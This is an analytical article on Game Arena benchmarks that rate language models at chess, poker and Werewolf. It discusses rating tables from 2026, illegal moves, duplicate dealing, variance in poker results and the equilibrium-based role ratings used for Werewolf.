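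### The ratings of early 2026

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran the early 2026 round robin twice, once from the normal starting position and once from a set of 20 common openings.

| Model | Normal start | Set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
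| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking does not match the models' general reputation or their release dates. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, is rated almost 300 points higher. The older o3 is also ahead of GPT-5.2, though their intervals overlap. The poker ranking was very different, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the losers.

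To find out at what stage games were won, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every position and converted its evaluations into chances of winning. They averaged these over all of a model's games, matching positions by how far each game had progressed. The models were roughly level in the opening and diverged in the middlegame. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's chances then rose steadily against every opponent except Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while those of DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models fell.

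Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the stronger models make better decisions in the middlegame and endgame. This is probably right, but the curves would look much the same if a weak model made mistakes at a constant rate from the first move. The engine's evaluation at move 30 reflects all earlier mistakes, so the gap would still grow. Measuring how much each move worsened the position in each phase of the game would distinguish the two explanations.

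### Illegal moves

The retries are more direct evidence that play deteriorates. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average against every opponent, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. o3 and the two Grok models needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five and often more than ten. Each model needed more retries against stronger opponents.

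When a game had many retries, only about 10% to 20% of them came in its first half. One common mistake was answering a check with a move that left the king in check. The weaker models probably run out of memorised openings and then have to reconstruct unfamiliar positions from the text. A losing model also faces more checks and threats, which restrict its legal moves, so bad positions may cause some of the increase in retries. This would also explain why models attempt more illegal moves against strong opponents.

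Under the retry rule, the same number of retries carries a higher risk of forfeit when they are concentrated in one part of the game. If a model makes 40 moves and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being illegal, it will need about ten retries per game. It forfeits only if four attempts in a row at the same move are illegal. The chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, on each move and about 6% over the whole game. If the same ten retries all fall in the last 20 moves, each attempt there must have about a 34% chance of being illegal, and the risk of a forfeit rises to about one game in four.

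In practice the attempts are not independent, so the true risk of a forfeit could be higher. The harness does not explain what was wrong with a move, and a model that has put a bishop on the wrong square in its reasoning may make the same mistake again. The three retries protect a model that makes occasional mistakes but do little for one that has lost track of the board. With no retries, a model that fails on 1% of its attempts would forfeit about a third of its games, and the ranking would mostly measure accuracy in writing legal moves.

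### Testing for memorised openings

Every model preferred the Sicilian Defence, so a model could have earned part of its rating by knowing that opening well. In the second tournament, each game began from one of the 20 most popular openings on the chess website Lichess, with each side's first move already made.

Every model kept its rank except the two Gemini models, which swapped places. The swap means little because their intervals overlap in both tournaments. The models again diverged in the middlegame, and most illegal moves again came late. A model's rank evidently does not depend on being able to play its usual opening.

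The test is weaker as evidence about memory in general. A game has barely begun after one move each, and the Sicilian itself is defined by its first two moves. The 20 openings are also the most popular ones, so chess books and websites discuss them at length, and a model that has memorized Sicilian theory may well have memorized the others too. Shuffling the pieces on the back rank, as in Chess960, would remove nearly all opening theory. If the models still ranked in the same order, memory would be an unlikely explanation.

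### The ratings of November 2026

By November 2026 the field had grown to 39 models. Game Arena now plays at most 40 games per pair and stops earlier once it is clear which model ranks higher. Plomecka and colleagues report 8,838 chess games in all. The table lists the top ten models and a few others. The last column shows how much a model writes per move, including its reasoning, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text that average somewhat less than a word.

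| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608 to 1687 | 16,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422 to 1496 | 11,455 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400 to 1467 | 6,684 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 1352 to 1438 | 3,436 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 1334 to 1406 | 2,993 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1343 | 1297 to 1380 | 4,032 |
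| 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | 1276 to 1347 | 9,176 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275 to 1352 | 2,231 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 1206 to 1281 | 13,786 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1235 | 1193 to 1268 | 5,494 |
| 17 | o3 | 931 | 880 to 970 | 19,572 |
| 19 | Grok 4.7 | 844 | 792 to 882 | 29,989 |
| 26 | Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 641 to 727 | 6,409 |
| 39 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | −111 to 78 | 7,244 |

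Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first. Its 188-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash implies an expected score of about 75% against that model. Grok 4.7 writes ten times as much per move as Gemini 4 Argon but is rated more than 500 points lower, so writing more does not in itself make a model stronger.

Six of the top seven models come from Google, whose staff also run the platform. The published code and game records make it unlikely that the organisers favour their own models during play. A likelier explanation is that Google's models have learned more chess. Results from other board games fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 won 54 games against GPT-5.6 Sol, drew one and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action (a game about joining up one's pieces), but it lost all eight of their chess games. Eight games is a small sample, but the models' chess ratings, 693 for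 Claude Opus 5 and 1134 for GPT-5.6 Sol, are based on many more games and also show that GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger at chess. All five games reward planning ahead on a board that both players can see in full. If a chess rating mainly measured that ability, Claude Opus 5 should do better at chess, given its results in the other four games. Chess also has by far the largest literature of the five, so the models' developers may differ in how much of it they used for training.

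### A worked example of a relative scale

Five of the 11 models rated in early 2026 were still in the full ranking of 39 models in November. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from a rating of 189 to 0, but this does not mean that it became weaker. The lowest-rated model defines zero on the scale. In early 2026 that was DeepSeek V3.2, which was no longer ranked in November, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the lowest.

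If nothing else had changed, every other rating would also have dropped by 189 points, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview would have gone from 1297 to 1108. Its actual rating in November was 1215. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 1108 to 1215 points, which the new zero cannot explain.

The 107-point increase has several possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had re-entered in September under an updated harness, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview had not. The opponents were also different. The most important reason may be that 40 games are too few to measure gaps this large. The two leads mean odds of about 590 to 1 and 1,090 to 1, so both estimates depend on the results of models in between, and the errors in those results accumulate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating alone has a margin of error of nearly 100 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

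Smaller rating gaps are more stable. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 288 points ahead of o3 in early 2026 and 284 points ahead in November, although both ratings had fallen by about 80 points. That drop is not evidence by itself that either model became worse at chess. Gemini 3 Flash Preview also fell from second place to twelfth because stronger models had joined.

### How strong the models are on a human scale

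Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues placed their models on an outside rating scale for chess programs by matching them against Stockfish at several reduced strengths, each with an approximate rating on that scale. Suppose a model scores 70% against a setting rated 1300 and 30% against one rated 1600. By the Elo formula, these scores put the model 147 points above the first setting and 147 points below the second, so both suggest a rating of about 1450.

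If a model loses every game against Stockfish's weakest setting, the results show only that it is weaker than that setting. A model can also forfeit a game after four attempts at an illegal move. A forfeit lowers its estimated strength as much as a checkmate does, whereas a club player's rating reflects almost no such losses.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used an opponent closer to human play: Maia-1100, a neural network trained to predict the moves of amateurs rated around 1100 on Lichess. Thirteen language models, including o3 and DeepSeek-V3, played more than 800 games in four modes. None beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a program that chose its moves at random.

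The earlier version, *ChessArena* (2025), helps explain the losses to random play. Most of the models could not reliably tell from the coded position which moves were legal, but the legal moves they found were generally better than random ones. Such models should not often be checkmated by a random player, so illegal moves probably caused many of these defeats. Weaker models also drew games they should have won because they could not finish off opponents they had outplayed.

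Maia-1100 is a better benchmark than Stockfish with deliberate errors, but it probably plays better than the 1100-rated players it imitates. It chooses the most typical human move, so it avoids many of the one-off blunders that lose games for real players. Maia-1100 topped two leaderboards in *ChessArena*, with ratings of 1979 and 2220. Those ratings show only that it was far ahead of the language models.

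Liu and colleagues also trained their own chess model. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the trained model played almost as well as much larger reasoning models. It was rated 1776 in one set-up and 1472 in another, still well below Maia-1100. The experiment supports the view that chess ratings depend heavily on chess training. A small model can nearly match much larger ones by specialising, so a high chess rating need not indicate a generally more capable model.

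The 13 models in *ChessArena* were old by November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon was 717 points ahead of o3 on Game Arena. That lead implies an expected score of about 98% against o3. Gemini 4 Carbon might well beat Maia-1100, so the *ChessArena* result does not establish a limit on what language models can do. But the lead over o3 comes from games among language models, in which the stronger side often benefits from its opponent's illegal moves and lost queens. Maia-1100 makes no illegal moves, and nobody can infer from Game Arena's ratings how Gemini 4 Carbon would fare against it or against a club player.

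## Poker: luck, sample size and a different order of models

The better chess player usually wins, but a good poker player can lose for thousands of hands because of the cards. When Game Arena added poker in February 2026, its organisers used a very large number of hands and a special way of dealing to reduce the effect of luck. The models ranked quite differently than they had in chess, and the top chess model lost money.

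### The game and its unit of measurement

Game Arena uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players face each other, and "no-limit" means either may bet all their chips at any time. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a small blind of one chip from one player and a big blind of two chips from the other. Both players receive two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player who won't match a bet folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand from their private cards and the shared cards wins. Both players start every hand with 200 chips, or 100 big blinds, regardless of earlier results.

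In a sample hand from the technical report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, GPT-5 mini held a pair of tens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held a queen and a four. The first three shared cards included a queen and the last was a four, which gave Claude two pairs. Each model had put 20 chips into the pot by then, so Claude won 20 chips, or ten big blinds.

The standard measure of a poker win rate is BB/100, the number of big blinds a player wins per 100 hands. As a reference point, a player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and at most a whole one in the other, which averages to a loss of at most 75 BB/100.

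### How Game Arena deals the cards

The models play in episodes of 100 hands. Before each decision, the harness gives the model a full record of the episode so far, in a format adapted from PokerStars. After each hand, it also shows both players' private cards, even if someone folded. In ordinary poker, folded hands stay secret, so players take a long time to learn how often an opponent bluffs. The organisers wanted to see whether models adapt to their opponents, and revealing the cards gives the models more information to use within 100 hands. But the published win rates combine all the hands of an episode. Comparing the first 20 hands with the last 20 would be a better test of adaptation.

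To reduce the effect of luck, two models play every sequence of 100 deals twice, with seats and cards swapped. In the second run of the sample hand, Claude gets the tens and GPT-5 mini gets the queen and the four. If Claude won 20 chips with the weaker starting cards and then 12 with the tens, it would be 32 chips ahead, and the deal would not explain the lead because each model had played both hands. This method, known as duplicate dealing, is standard in tournaments between poker programs, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues believe that no earlier poker test of language models had used it.

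Swapping seats also matters because the dealer, who posts the small blind, acts last in every betting round after the first and so knows more before deciding. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer has a significant advantage when bet sizes are fixed.

Duplicate dealing doesn't remove all the luck. A model may fold in one run and call in the other, and later play then differs more as the models' assessments of each other diverge. The organisers therefore had each pair play 20,000 hands, made up of 10,000 deals played twice. The ten models formed 45 pairs, so the tournament took 900,000 hands, and each model played in 180,000 of them.

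### The results of February 2026

The third column gives the 95% bootstrap interval. The last three columns describe playing style by showing how often a model put in chips by choice, and how often it folded or re-raised from the big blind after the dealer raised.

| Model | BB/100 | 95% interval | Hands played | Folds | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 96% | 8% | 35% |
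| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 89% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 92% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 83% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 87% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 69% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 81% | 23% | 31% |
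| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 90% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 is clearly first, and GPT-5 mini, which would have lost less by folding every hand, is clearly last. Grok 4's interval overlaps those of both Claude models, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues are generous to place it in a top tier with GPT-5.2 and o3 and to describe its interval as largely separate from those of the middle tier.

Playing many hands is not enough to win. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both played at least nine hands in ten, yet their results differ by more than 140 BB/100. As the dealer, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands, so it often reached later betting rounds with poor cards and evidently played them badly. The Claude models made money more passively, mostly by calling raises.

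By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded too often, giving up many hands that other models, and programs that compute near-optimal play, would have kept. In 100 hands, a player has the big blind 50 times. Against an opponent who always raises, Gemini's 44% folding rate would lose 22 big blinds, while GPT-5.2's 8% rate would lose four. Some of the folded hands would have lost money anyway, so the extra folds cost less than the 18-blind difference. Still, Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 65% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model in the field and the one that raised most often.

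### How many hands are enough

As with chess ratings, more play narrows the margin of error. If every hand has the same variance and does not depend on the others, the 95% margin in BB/100 is about

196 × s / √n

where n is the number of hands and s is the standard deviation of the result of one hand, in big blinds. GPT-5.2's margin of about ±7 on 180,000 hands implies that s is roughly 15. With 3,800 hands, the same formula gives a margin of ±48.

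PokerBattle, a 2025 online event, was on that scale, with nine models playing no-limit hold'em for five days. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, the developer Max Pavlov built it, each model started with $100,000 in play money, and they played 3,799 hands with blinds of $10 and $20. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won with a profit of $36,691. This is 1,835 big blinds, or 48 BB/100, about the same as the margin of error. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives profits of $33,641 (44 BB/100) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 (38 BB/100) for Grok. The differences between the three are far too small to rank them.

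With this much noise, the luckiest of nine equally strong players would on average end up between 35 and 40 BB/100 ahead. TechRadar credits o3 with the most consistent play, but most of its profit could have been luck. But all three of PokerBattle's leaders also made money on Game Arena, so they may well be good players ranked in the wrong order.

The margin of ±48 is only a rough guide, because neither assumption behind the formula holds exactly. The variance per hand depends on how a model plays. Over the same number of hands, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a margin of ±4 and Grok 4 has a margin of ±12, probably because a model that keeps re-raising builds larger pots than one that keeps folding. At 3,800 hands, these margins would be ±28 and ±83. PokerBattle also seated more than two models at a table, which changes the size and frequency of the pots a player contests. Hands are also not independent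 when models remember earlier ones and adapt to them. Game Arena accounts for this by resampling whole episodes to compute its intervals.

A similar example is an older match in which the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 BB/100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, *AIVAT*). With s at 15, the formula gives a margin of error of about ±10 BB/100 for that many hands.

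Burch and colleagues propose to subtract luck from the results instead of playing more hands. Suppose both players have bet all their chips and one has an 80% chance of winning. That player will end up 100 big blinds ahead or 100 behind, depending on the last card. The expected result before the card is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or +60. The method adds the expected result and subtracts the value of the position after the card:

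- if the player wins, 100 + 60 − 100 = 60
- if the player loses, −100 + 60 + 100 = 60

The player gets the same credit either way. If the estimates of a position's value are poor, these corrections remove less of the luck, but they still average out to zero, so they cannot favour one player in the long run.

The full method also corrects for a player's own random choices and considers the other cards that player might have held. In a match between a program and people, it reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so reaching the same conclusion took 44 times fewer hands. The same reduction would have cut PokerBattle's margin from ±48 to about ±7. But the full method requires the exact probability of each action a player might choose. A poker program can supply these probabilities, but researchers would have to estimate a language model's by asking it for the same decision many times. The correction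 for the cards alone needs only the known odds of the deck and could be applied to Game Arena's records now.

### Chips won and matches won

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted how many matches each model won against each opponent. GPT-5.2 beat all nine, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches. o3 lost only to GPT-5.2 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 came third in chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

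A player can lose most matches and still make money. For example, a player who wins 100 big blinds in each of four matches and loses 20 in each of six others finishes 280 ahead. Grok 4 did best against GPT-5 mini, winning 90% of their matches. A model's overall win rate, measured in big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100), is the average over its nine opponents. Winning 200 BB/100 against GPT-5 mini would therefore add about 22 BB/100 to that average, most of Grok 4's overall win rate.

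GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in this table, accounts for 95 of the 139 BB/100 that the four losing models lost between them. Without it, the order behind GPT-5.2 and o3 could easily change. Chips are still a sensible measure, since winning them is the aim of poker and taking advantage of a weak opponent is a skill. But Grok 4's third place in chips does not mean that it would beat most of the other models one on one.

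### What the prompt contributes

The organisers wrote the poker prompt with help from professional players. It instructs the model to win as many chips as possible on average, and recommends playing close to the game-theoretic optimum but departing from it when the opponent shows a weakness. The model also has to explain each decision using standard poker concepts, such as the size of a call relative to the pot.

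Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that their prompts are as neutral as possible, so that the play reflects the models' own abilities. Stating the aim is consistent with this, since a model might otherwise play safe to protect its chips. The recommended strategy is harder to defend as neutral, because it makes a decision that players would otherwise have to make themselves. The tournament therefore measures how well a model follows a professional's advice, and doesn't show which models would have found that strategy unaided. The comparison is still fair because every model gets the same advice, but some may benefit from it more than others. A second tournament with only the aim in the prompt would measure how much the advice affects each model's results.

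The advice clearly did not produce optimal play. An optimal strategy would at least break even on average when the players alternate seats, but four models have intervals entirely below zero. The ten models' styles also differ too much for all of them to be close to optimal, with re-raises from the big blind ranging from 6% to 57%. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions don't match their reasoning. It also reports that language models cannot compete with conventional poker algorithms, so GPT-5.2's +46.6 is a lead over other language models and is little evidence of its strength against a specialised program.

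### The chess leader loses money

Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in both chess and Werewolf in early 2026, but eighth of ten in poker. The two Claude models finished near the bottom in chess but made a profit in poker. Across the ten models that played both games, the rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

In Google's announcement of 2 February, Kelly put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top in chess and Werewolf, and said the poker ranking would follow on 4 February. Until then, viewers could watch a poker knockout among the top eight models, with commentary from the professionals Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models held the top spots "in all rankings". The article appears to predate the final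 poker ranking, in which they came eighth and sixth.

The reversal is good evidence that results in one game cannot replace results in another, but weaker evidence that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reasons badly about hidden information. Much of its loss may come from folding too often, which a different prompt might correct. In Diplomacy, a small model won far more games with a prompt that encouraged it to attack. An easy test would be to tell Gemini 3 Pro Preview to fold less and see whether its poker results improve.

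### The ratings of October 2026

By 8 October 2026 Game Arena had rated 28 models at poker. The newer ranking counts each 100-hand episode only as a win, a draw or a loss, so a model can no longer rise by winning a large number of chips from one weak opponent. Plomecka and colleagues report 29,932 episodes, an average of 79 per pair of models. The table shows the top six models and a selection of the others.

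| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 418 to 458 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 403 to 433 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 412 | 396 to 431 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 367 to 392 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 | 362 to 391 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5 | 375 | 362 to 389 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 363 | 351 to 375 |
| 13 | o3 | 333 | 320 to 345 |
| 18 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 313 | 301 to 326 |
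| 22 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 297 | 282 to 312 |
| 26 | GPT-5 mini | 209 | 184 to 233 |
| 27 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 187 | 157 to 213 |
| 28 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | −76 to 66 |

OpenAI's models hold the first three places, but their intervals overlap. Five models from the February tournament are still in the ranking, in the same order as before, although the measure and most of the opponents have changed. Grok 4, the model most likely to do worse under the new measure, is no longer in the ranking.

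The ratings are much closer together than in chess, where they span more than 1,600 points. Luck is a large part of the reason, since it decides many 100-hand episodes. Suppose one model is better than another by 20 big blinds per 100 hands, and the standard deviation per hand is 15 big blinds. The better model then wins about 55% of 100-hand episodes, which gives it a rating lead of 37 points. It would win 66% of 1,000-hand episodes and lead by 118 points, or 91% of 10,000-hand episodes and lead by 400. A small rating gap in poker can therefore reflect a large difference in skill, so poker gaps are not comparable with chess gaps.

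The poker and chess rankings still differ, though less than before. For the 28 models, the rank correlation between the poker ratings and the chess ratings of November 2026 is 0.34. GPT-6 Astra is near the top in both games, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the top seven of 39 models in chess but are the bottom two in poker. Not all of Google's models show this gap, since Gemini 3.7 Flash is fourth in chess and fifth in poker.

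Gemini 3.5 Flash is so far behind that even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview should beat it in three out of four episodes. It may fold too often, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did, or it may lose chips by repeatedly attempting illegal actions, which count as checks or folds. The released game records would show which explanation is right, and only folding too often would be a weakness in strategy.

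## Werewolf: rating players who hold different roles

In chess and heads-up poker, two models have the same role, and the better one should win in the long run. Werewolf, which Game Arena added in February 2026, has eight players on two unequal teams. Each player has a secret role and wins or loses with teammates it did not choose. The organisers therefore had to make the two sides roughly even and then work out how much each model had contributed to its team's result.

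### One night and one day

Two of the eight players are Werewolves and know each other. The other six form the village, which has one Seer, one Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. None of these six knows anyone else's role. The village wins by voting out both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win as soon as they equal the other remaining players in number.

At night the Doctor acts first and chooses a player to protect. The Seer then picks a player and learns that player's role. Finally the two Werewolves vote on whom to kill. The second sees the first one's vote, and if they disagree, nobody dies. Suppose the Doctor protects Anna, the Seer discovers that Ben is a Werewolf, and Ben and his partner choose Carl. In the morning the moderator announces Carl's death and reveals that he was a Villager.

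The seven survivors now speak in turn, for at most two rounds. If the Seer accuses Ben, the village gets its best lead, but the Werewolves also learn whom to kill next. Ben can answer that he is the real Seer and accuse someone else, and the other players have no direct way to check either claim. The players then vote one after another. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game and must reveal their role. If the vote is tied, everyone stays.

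The village has little room for error. If the Werewolves kill someone every night and the village votes out one of its own on each of the first two days, the village loses. If the village voted out a random player each day and the Seer and Doctor did nothing, it would win only 23% of the time.

The harness gives each model the rules, its role, any information it is entitled to, and a log of past events that includes its own earlier reasoning. It also instructs the model to put its team's victory above its own survival, since a Villager's death can help the team if it exposes a Werewolf. The model replies with private reasoning and either a public message, a vote or a night action. A model that repeatedly gives unreadable answers loses only that turn, rather than forfeiting the game as in chess.

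### Making the two sides even

Under the usual rules, the village won far too often. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to a simple plan the models soon found, in which the Seer announces its role at once and the Doctor protects it every night. The Werewolves then can't kill the Seer, who exposes them one by one.

The organisers tested rule changes by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules.

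| Rules | First speaker and voter | After a tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random elimination | Yes | Yes | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| Second version | Random | Random elimination | No | Yes | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Third version | Fixed | No elimination | No | Yes | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Final version | Rotates | No elimination | No | No | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

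The final version makes four changes: the Doctor may not protect itself, the Doctor may not protect the same player on consecutive nights, a tie eliminates nobody, and the first speaker and first voter change every round. The village still has an advantage, but a much smaller one.

The table offers only weak support for the organisers' account of the problem. The ban on consecutive protection is the rule that directly breaks up the partnership of Seer and Doctor, yet when it was added in the last step, the village's win rate fell by just 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about six points. Most of the fall came one step earlier, when the speaking order and the rule for ties changed together. The rule for ties may well have mattered more, because a day without an elimination wastes one of the village's few chances to remove a Werewolf, and another killing usually follows. A test that changed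 one rule at a time would show how much each one mattered.

The balance also depends on which model is playing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues expect other models to produce different win rates, and use self-play only to compare sets of rules. The same rules would favour the Werewolves if the model were much better at lying than at detecting lies.

### What a raw win rate mixes together

Suppose two equally good models play under the final rules, and each wins 56.7% of its games on the village side and 43.3% as a Werewolf. If one is randomly made a Werewolf in 40% of its games and the other in 10%, their overall win rates will be 51.3% and 55.4%, a four-point difference due entirely to chance.

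In a small tournament, this luck can decide the ranking. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports an earlier ranking of seven models, based on ten matches per pair (210 in all), with ratings that take roles into account. Game Arena played 31,472 games with eight models. If the seats were shared evenly, each model would have filled about 31,000 seats, and the share of Werewolf seats would have been nearly the same for every model.

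With so many games, weighting the roles is the harder problem. Half of all seats belong to Villagers, so a raw win rate depends most on the role with the least to do, and games played as the Seer count for only an eighth. A Villager is also one of six players on its side, so even an excellent one will lose many games through its teammates' mistakes.

### Rating by an imaginary game

For their main ranking, the organisers adapted a method that Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had devised for chatbots. It treats the evaluation itself as a game between three imaginary players. Players A and B each choose a model, and the role player chooses the role in which to compare them. If v(m, r) is the share of games that model m won in role r, the payoffs are

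A: v(a, r) − v(b, r)

B: v(b, r) − v(a, r)

Role player: |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|

A and B each score higher when their model has the better record in the chosen role. The role player scores higher when the two models' records in that role differ more, whichever model is ahead. This is meant to give more weight to roles that distinguish good models from bad ones.

The organisers then look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no player has a reason to change its choice. A referee could draw a role and two models at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tell each player its own part of the draw. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by choosing something else. There are usually many such equilibria, so the organisers take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which spreads its probabilities most evenly. They avoid a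 Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, because it could put all its weight on a single role and so magnify the noise in that role's results.

A model's rating is its average advantage over B's choices:

R(m) = Σ p(b, r) × [v(m, r) − v(b, r)]

Here p(b, r) is the probability that B fields model b in role r. An invented example with two models and two roles shows how this works.

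| | Win rate as Werewolf | Win rate as Seer |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 60% |
| Model Y | 40% | 64% |

If A chooses model X, B chooses model Y and the role is Werewolf, A gets 10 points, B gets −10 and the role player gets 10. If the role is Seer instead, A gets −4, B gets 4 and the role player gets 4. When A and B choose the same model, everyone gets zero.

One equilibrium is for both to choose X with the role of Werewolf. Switching to Y would cost either of them ten points, and the role player gets nothing whatever it does. By this equilibrium X has a rating of 0 and Y a rating of −10. But both choosing Y with the role of Seer is also an equilibrium, and it gives Y a rating of 0 and X a rating of −4. The order of the two models depends on which equilibrium the organisers use, so the entropy rule does a good deal of work. It selects these probabilities:

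| Role | Models chosen by A and B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seer | Both Y | 36% |
| Seer | Both X | 20% |
| Werewolf | Both X | 20% |
| Werewolf | One X and one Y | 19% |
| Werewolf | Both Y | 5% |

B chooses X as a Werewolf about 30% of the time and as a Seer 20% of the time. Y's rating is therefore 0.30 × (−10) + 0.20 × 4, or −2.2. The same calculation for X gives zero. No model can have a positive rating in an exact equilibrium, because A would then gain by always choosing it. The best model is therefore rated at about zero and the others below it, so a negative rating does not mean that a model lost most of its games.

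Before solving for the equilibrium, the organisers also convert each difference in win rates into the probability that one model is truly better than the other in that role. If the records are noisy, this probability is close to one half, so the role counts for less.

### What the method adds

Liu and colleagues wanted ratings that nobody could distort by repeating the same test. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. After 250 copies, that model's Elo rank had dropped sharply, but its rank under their method had not changed. The method needed a special measure of entropy that counts duplicates as one option, and the protection failed with ordinary entropy. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only maximum entropy. If they used ordinary entropy, adding several near-identical models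 could still shift the Werewolf ratings, although nobody can add large numbers of extra roles to the game.

Liu and colleagues also gave the second model player the worst possible payoff for choosing the same model as the first. The Werewolf payoffs have no such penalty, which matters if one model is the best in every role. Both players would then always choose that model, the difference would be zero in every role, and the role player would have no reason to prefer any role. The entropy rule would weight the four roles equally, which is sensible but doesn't require game theory, and each rating would be the model's average distance from the leader. Gemini 3 Pro Preview appears to be close to such a leader, so the role player may have had little influence on the actual ratings.

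### The results of early 2026

The equilibrium ratings are in percentage points. The Elo ratings come from a separate calculation, in which a model scores against another whenever its team wins and the other's team loses.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 116 to 132 |
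| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

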